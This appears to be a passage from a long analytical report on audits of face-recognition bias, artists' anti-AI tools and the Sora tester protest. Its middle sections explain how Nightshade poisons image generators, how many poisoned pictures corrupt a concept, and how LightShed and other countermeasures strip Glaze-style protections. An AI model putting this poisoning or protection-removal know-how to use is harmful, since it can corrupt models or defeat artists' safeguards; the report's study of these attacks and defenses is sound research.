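IBM also reported a much better result than the auditors did. The New York Times relayed IBM's promise of a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy on darker-skinned women. IBM meant that it would make about a tenth as many errors, since accuracy was already about 65% and could not rise tenfold. On its own version of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for this group, compared with the 34.7% that Buolamwini and Gebru had found. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, so by their count IBM had only halved the errors.

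The two figures measure different things. IBM's software gives a confidence score with each label. IBM counted only labels with a score above 99%, while the auditors accepted whichever gender scored higher, however small the difference.

The next table shows how both figures could describe the same software. The bottom row is consistent with the auditors' result for about 271 women. The split between confident and less confident answers is invented.

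| Software's confidence | Women | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 99% or below | 71 | 39 | 54.9% |
| All answers | 271 | 46 | 17.0% |

In this example, IBM could truthfully report an error rate of about 3.5% by leaving out 71 women for whom its software was wrong more than half the time. The cut-off would probably also have excluded a larger share of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned people. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested the 2017 version, its confidence was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but often much lower for darker-skinned women. The new model may have behaved differently, and only IBM could say how many women were excluded.

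IBM's method is reasonable for a customer who uses the same cut-off and has a person check every uncertain case. It would be misleading for the door scanner, because a tenant stays outside whether the software matches her to someone else or its confidence falls below the cut-off. A company that reports accuracy this way should also publish, for each group, how often its software gives no usable answer.

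The auditors' figures have a milder version of the same problem. The auditors had to leave out any picture in which the software found no face, because there was no answer to mark. But Buolamwini herself had encountered this failure to detect a face, and a product that missed many dark-skinned faces could still have scored well on the faces it did detect.

Other measurements support the auditors. AI News reports that when Buolamwini reassessed IBM's software, it correctly classified 83.5% of darker-skinned women, an error rate of 16.5%. That is very close to the August result, so IBM doesn't appear to have made further progress in the months after its first update.

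### A task that the first audits left out

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of another test of face software, run in October 2019 on a set of celebrity photographs called CelebSET. By then Amazon was a target too, because Raji and Buolamwini had published its poor score in January 2019.

On gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon. At Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered, it was 19.10 points. This is better evidence that naming a company matters than the 2018 comparison, because Amazon had a gap of 31.37 points before the publicity and almost none nine months after it. The two Amazon figures aren't directly comparable, since they come from different photographs. Photographs of celebrities may also be easy for companies that train on pictures from the internet, and Microsoft had published a dataset of ten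 million such pictures. But Clarifai did badly on the same photographs, so they can't have been easy for every company.

Microsoft and Amazon did much worse at guessing age, with gaps of about 29 points between the groups, even though both had nearly eliminated the gap on gender. The obvious explanation is that they fixed the task they had been criticized for and didn't fix the related one. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because if engineers collect more pictures of darker-skinned women but label them only by gender, the software has no new examples from which to learn their ages.

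The people in the four groups also differed in age, which could explain some of the gap. If software guesses the ages of older people badly and one group contains more of them, that group will have more errors whatever its members' skin colour. Comparing people of the same age across the groups would be a fairer test and might shrink the gap, though we don't know by how much. The contrast with gender is still a good reason not to treat success on one task as proof that a company has made its face software fair in general.

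In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from most of the industry. One of the tasks was verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. False positives, in which the software matched two different people, were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

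A product that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of white faces might wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 100 pairs of Black faces. At the door scanner, a false match would let a stranger in, which is a different fault from the lockouts. A company could therefore fix the problem in the artist's film and still leave her neighbours less secure than lighter-skinned tenants.

Raji and Buolamwini accept that a narrow audit can lead companies to concentrate on the people and tasks it covers, but they think it can also direct attention to the most serious risk. An auditor could reduce the danger that companies will focus too narrowly by keeping some of her tests private.

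Raji and colleagues report that IBM and Kairos reduced auditors' access to their products. Whatever the reason, this made it harder for outsiders to check whether IBM ever closed its remaining gap of 16.71 points.

### Whose faces paid for the repair?

IBM's *Diversity in Faces*, the dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs that Crawford and Paglen criticised, was part of the company's response to Gender Shades. The Mercury News (2018) reported in June that IBM would release two sets of pictures that autumn to help researchers study bias. One would contain more than a million images, and the other would contain 36,000 faces, with equal numbers by ethnicity, gender and age.

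According to Raji and Buolamwini, IBM built the *Diversity in Faces* dataset to address the limitations that Buolamwini and Gebru's audit had exposed. Its pictures came from Flickr, where photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences that let other people reuse them. But a photographer who shared a picture of a birthday party hadn't agreed to its use in face-recognition research, and the guests may not have agreed to the picture being shared at all.

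IBM's measured improvement evidently didn't depend on releasing *Diversity in Faces*. Its updated software came out in February 2018, four months before the announcement, and Puri said the company had trained it on half a million other images but didn't say where they came from. Critics can fairly blame IBM for responding to a complaint about bias by creating a new privacy problem, but the dataset doesn't show that improving the software required one.

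A company could have paid volunteers to pose instead. This would have cost more, taken longer and perhaps produced fewer pictures, but it would have fixed the software without harming more people. An audit that publishes only error rates gives a company no incentive to choose the more expensive method.

The auditors faced a similar problem, because nobody had asked the parliamentarians individually whether they wanted to help test commercial software, although they were public figures and their portraits came from official websites under permissive licences. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, says that the league will no longer distribute the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. It offered the companies' original answers instead. Raji and colleagues devote much of their paper to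 such conflicts, in which auditors risk adding to the harm they are trying to measure.

### From better software to limits on police sales

In October 2019, *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538 Moratorium* (Buolamwini, 2019) urged Massachusetts legislators to stop the state's government from using face surveillance until the state had suitable rules, a demand that no software update could meet. Buolamwini thought the law should also cover software that estimates age, gender or race without identifying anyone. For example, she cited a report in The Intercept that IBM had given New York police tools for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Making such a tool more accurate could help police profile people, much as Powles and Nissenbaum feared.

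Gender Shades had already warned about police searches and said that someone needed to monitor how the authorities used these systems as well as how accurate they were. It would therefore be unfair for a company to object that Buolamwini had raised her demand after it met the earlier one. The two demands also went to different people, since she and Gebru wanted companies to fix and report a fault, while she wanted legislators to decide whether officials should have the technology at all.

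The companies imposed limits of their own in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. They differed a good deal:

- IBM left the market for facial recognition and shut down the service that the auditors had tested.
- Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely.
- Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until the US had a federal law on the subject.

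Some journalists credited Gender Shades for the companies' decisions. The research had given campaigners figures to quote, and shareholders had cited it in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police. But all three companies acted in the same month, more than two years after the study and within weeks of Floyd's death, so the protests better explain the timing. The Algorithmic Justice League cites both Floyd's murder and growing opposition to surveillance as background to the decisions.

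These limits are evidence against the idea that fixing a product settles the argument in a company's favour. Microsoft had almost eliminated its measured gap on gender, and in 2018 it could plausibly have told its critics that the problem was solved, but two years later it promised not to sell face recognition to police. A fix could still settle the argument for other products, because few companies face protests on the scale of those in 2020.

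It is harder to say what the companies gave up, because they published no figures on their earnings from police departments and a voluntary promise can expire. Microsoft's condition also left it free to start selling to police if a federal law allowed it. IBM withdrew most completely, but its product was the weakest of the three in the original audit, so it may have given up less by leaving than a market leader would have.

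Microsoft later removed the gender classification feature it had improved. The Algorithmic Justice League's anniversary page quotes the company's decision to stop offering a general-purpose tool for inferring gender, age or emotional state from faces, with gender classification to end in 2023. This addresses a deeper objection than the retraining did, since Buolamwini and Gebru had pointed out that two labels can't adequately describe transgender people. The decision also removes the age estimates, on which Microsoft had a gap of about 29 points.

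Nobody can now repeat the full 2017 test, because IBM and Microsoft have withdrawn the features it measured and the auditors no longer release the portraits. By 2025 Amazon still sold software that estimated gender and age, while Microsoft offered face recognition to customers it approved in advance. NIST had moved from occasional studies to continuous testing. It published recognition errors by sex, age and region of birth, and ran a separate programme for software that estimates age. These tests cover many more products than Gender Shades did, but companies choose whether to submit an algorithm, and the version they submit may not be the one they sell. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided that problem by testing the same commercial services that any other customer would use.

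## Laboratory experiments: artists' tools against AI and the countermeasures

Buolamwini and Gebru called on companies to make face-analysis software work equally well for everyone. Adam Harvey, who later documented Microsoft's face dataset for MegaPixels, instead wanted face detectors to fail. CV Dazzle, the make-up and hairstyles he designed for his 2010 master's thesis at New York University, hid a face from software but left it visible to people. The designs eventually stopped working, which would count as hardening if developers had learned from them how to detect the faces they hid.

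### CV Dazzle and the detector it defeated

Software has to find a face in a picture before it can work out whose face it is, so Harvey attacked that first step, detection. His target was Viola–Jones, a free and widely used detector that checked a picture for patterns of light and dark in some 20 to 25 stages. It relied heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, the symmetry of the face and the bridge of the nose. Harvey's make-up and hairstyles disrupted those patterns.

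In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey reports testing five looks against four versions of the detector, with the face hidden in 19 of the 20 tests. But the photographs resembled passport pictures, and he warns that different lighting would change the results. Five still photographs are weak evidence of how well the make-up would have worked on a street.

According to Harvey, security systems abandoned Viola–Jones between about 2013 and 2016. Face-recognition systems now find faces with convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from large numbers of examples. Since 2016, Harvey has advised people against using his first five looks. His HyperFace scarf, often described as adversarial fashion, confused the old detector differently, with a pattern that it detected as many faces. Harvey says this worked because many systems shared one detector, so a pattern that fooled one fooled them all. He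 says this is no longer true now that systems use neural networks.

None of this suggests that developers learned from CV Dazzle. They replaced the detector for everybody, when hardly anybody was wearing camouflage, and would have done so without knowing about the artwork. Similar networks also replaced older methods of recognising cars, animals and furniture, which no artist had tried to disguise.

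Harvey says that intelligence agencies around the world have studied make-up as camouflage and have referred to his project. He also mentions a 2017 video in which a former director of IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, talked about fooling face recognition with a few dots from a marker pen. So his work may have reached people who wanted to defeat it. But he doesn't name a study in which anyone trained software on faces wearing make-up, and the agencies' interest doesn't show that anyone fixed the weakness. To measure the effect of such training, a researcher would need to test Harvey's looks on two versions of the same detector, only one of them trained on disguised faces.

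Harvey regards CV Dazzle as a technique rather than a particular pattern, to be adapted as an army adapts its camouflage to new terrain. He designed two new looks for neural networks in 2020, though he lists test results only for the first five looks. If he is right, the failure of one look does not refute the idea, but wearers still depend on someone to keep designing new ones.

### How a disruption becomes training material

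Suppose the maker of the door scanner wants to defeat the artist's face paint, which keeps tenants out of the log. Its engineers could use augmentation, which means adding altered copies of ordinary pictures to the training data. They blur, darken or partly cover the faces but keep the right name on each, so the software learns to ignore such changes. They may do this without having seen the paint.

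Adversarial training is more deliberate. A program searches for the small change that confuses the current software most, and the engineers train the software to give the right answer anyway. Then they repeat the search, because the improved software has different weak points. In mathematical terms, they look for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε.

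Here x is a picture, y is the right answer, δ is the change to the picture, ε is the largest change considered, and L measures how wrong the software is. The expression in brackets is the error caused by the worst change, and training makes that error as small as possible on average.

Purification cleans the picture without changing the software. A second model estimates what the picture looked like before someone altered it, and the software works from that estimate.

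The artist's published pattern would make all of this easier. The engineers could paint it digitally onto 10,000 ordinary photographs, knowing the right answer for every one, and set some aside to test whether an update had worked. Her film of neighbours stuck outside gives them no comparable data. But hardening the software costs money and can make it slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the company has little reason to do it if only a few dozen people wear the paint.

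### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago that alter pictures to disrupt image generators, have together been downloaded more than 8.8 million times. Anyone who trains a model on pictures from the internet therefore has some reason to care about them.

A person can copy an illustrator's style by fine-tuning an existing image generator, which means training it a little further on her work. This takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The tool Glaze makes small changes to her pictures before she posts them. People see almost the same picture, but the generator's numerical representation of it now resembles that of another style. A model trained on her watercolours might then produce something closer to oil painting.

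For *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community. Of the artists asked, 93% rated the protection as successful, and 92% thought the changes were too small to spoil the art's value. When an artist had protected only a quarter of her online work, 87.2% still called it a success. In a follow-up survey of 151 volunteers, the success rate against deliberate countermeasures was above 85%. The respondents are good judges of style, but some of them probably wanted the tool to work, since the team recruited them through professional networks where many people opposed AI art, and many respondents refused payment.

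Nightshade attacks the generator instead of one person's customised copy. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but to the model it resembles a cat. The tool starts with a dog picture x and a cat picture a, and searches for a change δ that people won't notice but that brings F(x + δ) as close as possible to F(a), where F turns a picture into the model's numerical description of it. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

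In *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the team explains why this takes so few pictures. Generators train on hundreds of millions of images, but very few of those show any one thing. In a popular dataset of 600 million, more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. The team attacked four models, using 91 kinds of object and 30 styles of art:

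- With 50 poisoned pictures of a concept, the models got it wrong 70–80% of the time, compared with less than 8% before the attack. With 200, the figure was above 84%. The team checked its automatic scoring with 185 human raters.
- The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky".
- When the team made the pictures with one model and used them against another, the attack still succeeded 72–90% of the time.
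- After the team had poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, one leading model drew almost everything badly.

The small numbers of poisoned images depend on the set-up. Three of the models had already finished their main training and were then trained on only 100,000 new images. About 0.1% of training images show a dog, so roughly 100 of the new ones would, and 50 poisoned pictures would be half as many as the real ones.

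The fourth model was trained from scratch on a million images, and corrupting a concept in it took poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to that concept. The dataset of 600 million contains about 624,000 images related to dragons. If the same ratio held at that size, corrupting the concept of a dragon would take about 12,500 poisoned images. That is too many for a handful of illustrators to produce, though a well-organised community could.

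### Independent tests

Spawning says in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it got past Glaze in less than an hour. Its word alone isn't strong evidence, because it offers artists a different kind of protection, a service for opting out of AI training. Hönig, Rando and two colleagues ran a much more careful test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Three of the four worked at ETH Zurich and one at Google DeepMind.

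The researchers tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures and had it generate ten new ones. They repeated this for each tool, first without any countermeasure and then with each of four methods of weakening the protection, for a total of 15 combinations.

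Online workers then compared each result with a copy made from unprotected art. Five workers judged each pair, so every artist received 50 judgements on style and 50 on quality per combination. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the copy from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked.

The rate was already 30% without any attempt to defeat Glaze, whereas the Glaze team's results had implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues think the difference arose because they used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the Glaze team's. With Hönig and colleagues' best countermeasure, the median rate was above 40% for each of the three tools.

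In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team had objected that an earlier method of removing the protection worked only for famous painters, whose style the generator could already imitate. Hönig and colleagues found almost no difference between historical and contemporary artists. Their best method scored 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones.

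A rate of 50% would mean the tools had no effect, so at 40% they still had a little. Hönig and colleagues also let a forger try all four methods and keep the best picture each time, which did at least as well as copying unprotected art. But in that comparison the forger had four attempts at copying protected art and only one at copying unprotected art. Online workers may also miss faults that an illustrator would spot. The researchers had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose the tools' weaknesses. The researchers reply that ordinary people buy art, so a copy that satisfies them can take away an artist's customers, which seems right for commissioned illustration.

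Researchers learned only a little from the tools about how to defeat them. The best countermeasure relied on techniques that existed before the tools came out, much as happened with CV Dazzle. However, it was a variation on a countermeasure that the Glaze team had tested and reported as unsuccessful in its paper. By publishing that test, the team pointed others to the approach.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of learning from resistance. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used the publicly available tools to produce protected pictures, then trained a model to recognise the traces the tools leave. The model can estimate the hidden change and subtract it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms. If it did as well outside the laboratory, a company that had collected a million poisoned pictures would miss about 200. These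 would probably do no harm if they were spread over many concepts.

Keeping the program's code private doesn't prevent this. The Glaze team has not published its code, but Hönig and colleagues ran the Windows application instead. Anyone who can use such a tool can give it ordinary pictures and collect the altered versions that a countermeasure needs to learn from. Unlike the artist with the face paint, who could keep her pattern to herself, the makers of a tool for millions of illustrators can't keep it from the people it is meant to stop.

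Researchers soon used the countermeasures in further studies. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes running LightShed, without retraining it, on pictures protected with Glaze, Nightshade or both. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), a forger doesn't need a specialised tool to defeat image protection.

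Hönig and colleagues also stress that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture. Once someone has downloaded it, the artist can't change that copy, while a forger can wait for a better way around the protection. The researchers consider this disadvantage permanent, and it is the best reason to doubt that an improved version of Glaze will solve the problem.

### Is weak protection better than none?

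The Glaze team thanked Hönig and colleagues for the warning and confirmed much of what they had found. The countermeasure had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But the team said the countermeasure also destroys details of the style that the forger wants to copy, because it replaces many of a picture's pixels with a model's guesses. The damage is worst in faces and heavily textured art, and milder in flat colours, as in cartoons. The team later acknowledged that the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the team's reconstruction of the method, which weakens this objection.

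The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes aimed at this countermeasure. Hönig and colleagues say that the new version protects against the attacks they describe but doesn't protect pictures that artists had already posted. Publishing the attack therefore led the team to strengthen the artists' tool. We can date that change and identify its cause, which nobody has done for a change to an AI company's product.

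The two groups still disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though criminals sometimes get past them. The comparison is only partly right, because an improved firewall protects the whole computer from then on, while an improved Glaze does not change copies a forger has already saved, even if the artist treats her pictures again and reposts them.

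Hönig and colleagues fear that artists who trust the tools will post work that they would otherwise have kept offline. How much this matters depends on what artists would do without Glaze. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less, or had already done so. More than half of that group thought that posting less or removing work would significantly hurt their careers.

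An illustrator who has to advertise online loses little except some image quality by using Glaze, and it may stop a lazy forger. But if she would otherwise have stayed offline, Glaze could expose her to copying by encouraging her to post her work. Neither group measured how many artists were in each position, so we can't say whether the tools do more good than harm.

The LightShed researchers warned the toolmakers and share their code only for research. One of them says on the LightShed website that the aim is to "co-evolve defenses". But Hanna Foerster, the paper's lead author, told Fast Company Middle East that her team had considered much stronger alterations and couldn't guarantee that nobody would break them in another way. More random alterations would help to block LightShed, but might make the picture unrecognisable.

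### What AI companies have said

These experiments show that hardening is possible, but not that any company has done it. When MIT Technology Review asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI in 2023 how they might respond to Nightshade, none replied.

OpenAI later told the same magazine that it kept trying to make its products "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* took this as a sign that the tools work, but a company could call something abuse even if its defenses always stopped it. OpenAI's spokesperson had declined to discuss data poisoning directly. At most, the company expressed a general intention to harden its systems, without naming a countermeasure or a product that had one.

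Hönig's team included a Google DeepMind researcher, so someone at a major AI company knew in detail how to weaken the tools. That isn't evidence of hardening either. The team warned the toolmakers before publishing its findings, and it tested open models, not Google's. A company that wanted an advantage over artists would have had more reason to keep the findings secret.

In 2025, pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, spread widely online after OpenAI released a new image generator. According to the LightShed website, OpenAI then announced safeguards to block some requests for the styles of living artists. These safeguards don't stop the company from training on an artist's work, and the timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the Ghibli pictures rather than to Glaze.

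An outsider could look for hardening by fine-tuning successive releases of a generator on the same pictures, with and without Glaze. If Glaze stopped working while the generator copied unprotected pictures as well as before, the generator had changed, though perhaps not deliberately. The team designed Glaze around the generators of its day, so a company that adopts a new design for other reasons may escape the tool's effects by accident, just as CV Dazzle stopped working on newer face detectors. Only the company's own records could show that its engineers had trained on protected pictures to defeat the protection.

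Nightshade may already have helped AI companies in another way. The paper showed them that a few hundred pictures could corrupt a popular model, a weakness that vandals or commercial rivals could exploit as easily as artists could. Lovink and Rossiter thought critics give companies this kind of advice for free. It is unknown whether any company acted on it.

### Could the tools make licensing worthwhile?

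Artists might gain from these tools even if they all eventually fail. Shan, Ding and colleagues propose Nightshade as a strong disincentive to training without permission, because companies can easily ignore opt-out lists. If taking artists' work becomes risky enough, a company may prefer to pay for it. According to 80 Level, the developers' goal is to get AI companies to negotiate fair compensation.

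Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago team, also considered a more cooperative tool, which would track how much of artists' work a model had learned from so that they could claim a share of the profit. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, this was one of several ideas he offered a meeting of artists. Another was a tool that would make their art useless to anyone who scraped it. The illustrator Karla Ortiz preferred a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. But one artist in the Glaze survey wrote that they would have no problem with AI art if companies asked permission and paid.

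The threat of poisoning deters a company only while removing the poison costs more than buying a licence. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, according to the Nightshade paper. Suppose a company could license a collection of illustrations for $200,000, or take them and run a 40% risk of ruining a model that cost $600,000 to train. The expected loss from taking them is $240,000, so the licence is cheaper. Now suppose that a detector like LightShed costs $30,000 to build and run, and removes nearly all the risk. Taking the illustrations then costs about $170,000 less than licensing them. The poison can't raise the company's costs by more than the price of the cheapest way around it, however much damage it could do.

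The effect on artists largely depends on what the company does with the protected pictures it detects. If it discards them, nobody gets paid, but artists who objected to the training get what they asked for, and more reliably than through an opt-out list. If it removes the protection and trains on the pictures, the artists get neither money nor control. LightShed can both detect protected pictures and clean them, so we can't predict from its detection rate which outcome to expect. A company that removes a protection would also find it harder to claim that it didn't know the artist objected, which could matter in court.

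Even many licensing deals wouldn't prove that the tools had worked, because companies might also sign them in response to lawsuits. Ortiz and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, before Nightshade existed. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, and Disney and Universal were suing Midjourney, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of LightShed. An illustrator with 200 pictures may be among the last to benefit if companies start paying, because she can't threaten an expensive trial or offer millions of images in one contract, as a large studio can.

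## Testimony and campaigns: when companies use artists and protest for publicity

Artists who use Glaze are trying to keep AI companies away from their work, but about 300 others agreed to help OpenAI. In 2024 the company gave them early access to Sora, an unreleased model that turned written descriptions into video. On 26 November some of them opened Sora to the public and published a letter accusing OpenAI of exploiting them.

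The protesting artists' testimony is good evidence of what OpenAI promised them and which conditions it attached, which no outside test could have revealed. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI gained, because they couldn't see what its engineers did with their feedback or whether their videos made anyone think better of the company.

### Three hours of public access

OpenAI had announced Sora in February with sample videos, but nine months later only its chosen testers could use it. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the protesters set up a page that let anyone type a description and get a video.

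Goldman (2024) explained in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the protesting artists had shared only access to Sora's API, the connection through which outside programs send requests to it. OpenAI ended the protest after about three hours by cutting that connection. Leaking Sora's code, as Artnet News reported the artists had done, would have been much more serious, because people with a copy of the model could have gone on using it.

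By then the public had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). Jake Elwes, whose drag portraits Grba had criticised, organised the letter with an anonymous "hacktivist". Elwes asks why artists shouldn't use OpenAI's intellectual property if OpenAI can use theirs. The protesters knew the leak would cost them their access to Sora and to any later OpenAI programme.

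The protest probably gave Sora more of the free advertising that the artists had objected to providing. People who got through the queue posted their videos, and Goldman quotes a user who called the results "incredible".

### Two complaints in one letter

In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accuse OpenAI of using artists as unpaid testers and for "art washing". They say artists looked for bugs, gave feedback and experimented for a company worth $150 billion. This work would benefit the company's system. They also say the artists' videos would benefit its image by presenting Sora as useful to people like them. Both accusations could be true, but they need different evidence and different remedies.

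OpenAI largely confirmed what the artists said about testing. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator*, that hundreds of artists had "shaped Sora's development, helping prioritize new features and safeguards". This is better evidence for Lovink and Rossiter's "home improvement" than Google's joke about the handcart, because OpenAI said what kind of help it had received. But it didn't name any particular feature, and a company defending its treatment of artists has a reason to exaggerate their influence. To find out how much the artists improved Sora, we would need their bug reports and the versions of Sora from before and after the testing.

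These artists had also agreed to help OpenAI as invited testers, and they did so before any of them protested the terms. Lovink and Rossiter, by contrast, were writing about people who attack a system and improve it by accident.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. This didn't address the artists' complaint, which was about pay. If each of the 300 artists had spent 20 hours on Sora, paying them $50 an hour would have cost $300,000, which OpenAI could have afforded. Instead, according to the artists' letter, it offered a competition in which a few of them would have their films screened, for minimal compensation.

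The main evidence of art washing is a rule that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist shared it. Suppose the testers make 1,000 videos, of which 300 are good, and the company approves 100 of the good ones. Even if every artist is honest, the public then sees only good videos from a tool that fails 70% of the time.

OpenAI may have had another reason for the rule, since a video model can produce convincing fake footage of real people and a company would want to catch that before it spread. The artists don't say how many videos OpenAI rejected or why, so their testimony is better evidence of the rule than of the motive behind it. OpenAI's statement to Gizmodo did not deny or defend the rule.

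The letter's signers say they don't object to AI as an artistic tool, and that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they did. They recommend open-source video models and encourage artists to train their own, though they admit many people lack the equipment. Unlike the critics of face recognition who wanted it withdrawn, these artists wanted better terms. They asked OpenAI to become more open and "more artist friendly", and they asked toolmakers in general for fair compensation. An outsider could check whether OpenAI started paying testers, but "artist friendly" is so vague that the company could claim it at any time.

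### Should they have expected it?

Tim Boucher, an artist who works with AI, sympathized somewhat with the protesters but found their complaint confusing. He wrote that software companies have long relied on unpaid work by their users, and that inviting artists to try a product early is obviously part of publicizing it. He wondered why people who disliked this had signed up.

Boucher's objection is strong against the claim that OpenAI tricked the artists into doing publicity. It is weaker against the complaint about approval, because an artist can expect a company to advertise her work and still expect to be free to criticise the product. According to the letter, OpenAI had promised that the artists would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". A red teamer deliberately looks for a system's faults, and a company that decides which results she may share can keep those faults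 from the public. Whether OpenAI broke a promise or only negotiated tough terms depends on the wording of the agreement and on what it told the artists before they accepted. Boucher also thought that AI companies should pay artists and listen to them.

The signers decided as a group not to answer Artnet News's questions. The reporter had asked whether they feared repercussions, whether OpenAI had the legal right to stop them from sharing their videos, and whether a public release of Sora would end their complaint that OpenAI was keeping it for a chosen few. Without an answer to the last question, it is hard to judge what happened next.

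### What became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, adults could use it wherever ChatGPT was available, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The release partly met the complaint about exclusivity, and presumably made the approval rule pointless, since OpenAI could hardly review every video before a customer posted it. But the protest probably didn't cause the release, because the artists' own letter mentions a possible public release and a company is unlikely to plan one in two weeks.

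OpenAI had described the suspension of the artists' access as temporary and promised to keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. It could have kept that promise in full without addressing the complaints that testers were unpaid and could not publish freely.

OpenAI introduced a second version of Sora, with sound and a new app, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Less than six months later, it announced that it was discontinuing Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API.

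The reasons given for Sora's closure in 2026 had nothing to do with artists, although the timeline could suggest that their 2024 protest led to it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power at a time when OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reported that the app was also losing popularity.

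Sora may return as a tool for professionals. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a new company that would sell it to film-makers, according to the summary by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it wasn't clear whether the new company would get the model itself. If the deal goes ahead, the artists' unpaid feedback could help a business they had never dealt with.

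### Who decides what the public hears

Companies also support individual artists. Artnet News mentioned Alexander Reben, OpenAI's first resident artist, as an example of the company's efforts to give artists access and funding. A residency can be generous support for the artist or inexpensive advertising for the company, depending on terms such as who owns the work and whether the artist may criticise the company. The article doesn't give these terms.

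Artists in OpenAI's Sora programme got free access to Sora and didn't have to produce anything. Most received no money. In return for access, they had to keep details of Sora's development confidential and get OpenAI's approval before sharing their videos, so an artist who disliked Sora could stop using it but couldn't easily show anyone why.

Critics can take part in testing and still speak independently. Members of the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!), a group of artists critical of generative AI, joined the AI testing at the DEF CON hacking convention in 2023. They then published their own account, which let them criticise the test as well as the models. Such accounts are useful evidence of how a test treats its participants, but participants can't tell from the event itself whether a company later fixed the problems they found.

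AI companies have accepted looser control over some technical evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that staff from the nonprofit METR would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

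The right to redact gives a company less power than the right to approve. If OpenAI ignored an artist's request to share a video, the video stayed private, whereas an evaluator's report comes out unless the company acts. But a delay can still make a warning about a model much less useful if the company has replaced the model by the time the report comes out. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften her criticism without any formal pressure. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided these problems because they tested products that anyone could buy and needed no company's permission to publish.

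The companies have a practical reason to treat evaluators differently from artists. A safety report that needed the company's approval would reassure hardly anyone, so an evaluator's praise is valuable only if she is free to criticise. An artist's praise also loses value when it needs approval, but only once viewers know about the requirement. Someone who saw an artist's Sora video before the protest might have taken it as an honest demonstration. After reading the letter, she had reason to wonder what OpenAI had held back. That is probably how the letter damaged the art washing, if it did, but we would need a survey to find out how many viewers changed their minds.

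### The founder who welcomed the graffiti

OpenAI wanted to see the artists' work before the public did, whereas Avi Schiffmann, the founder of the start-up Friend, says he wanted strangers to write whatever they liked on his posters. Friend sells a pendant with a microphone that picks up sound throughout the wearer's day. An AI model generates comments on the audio, which the first version sent as text messages.

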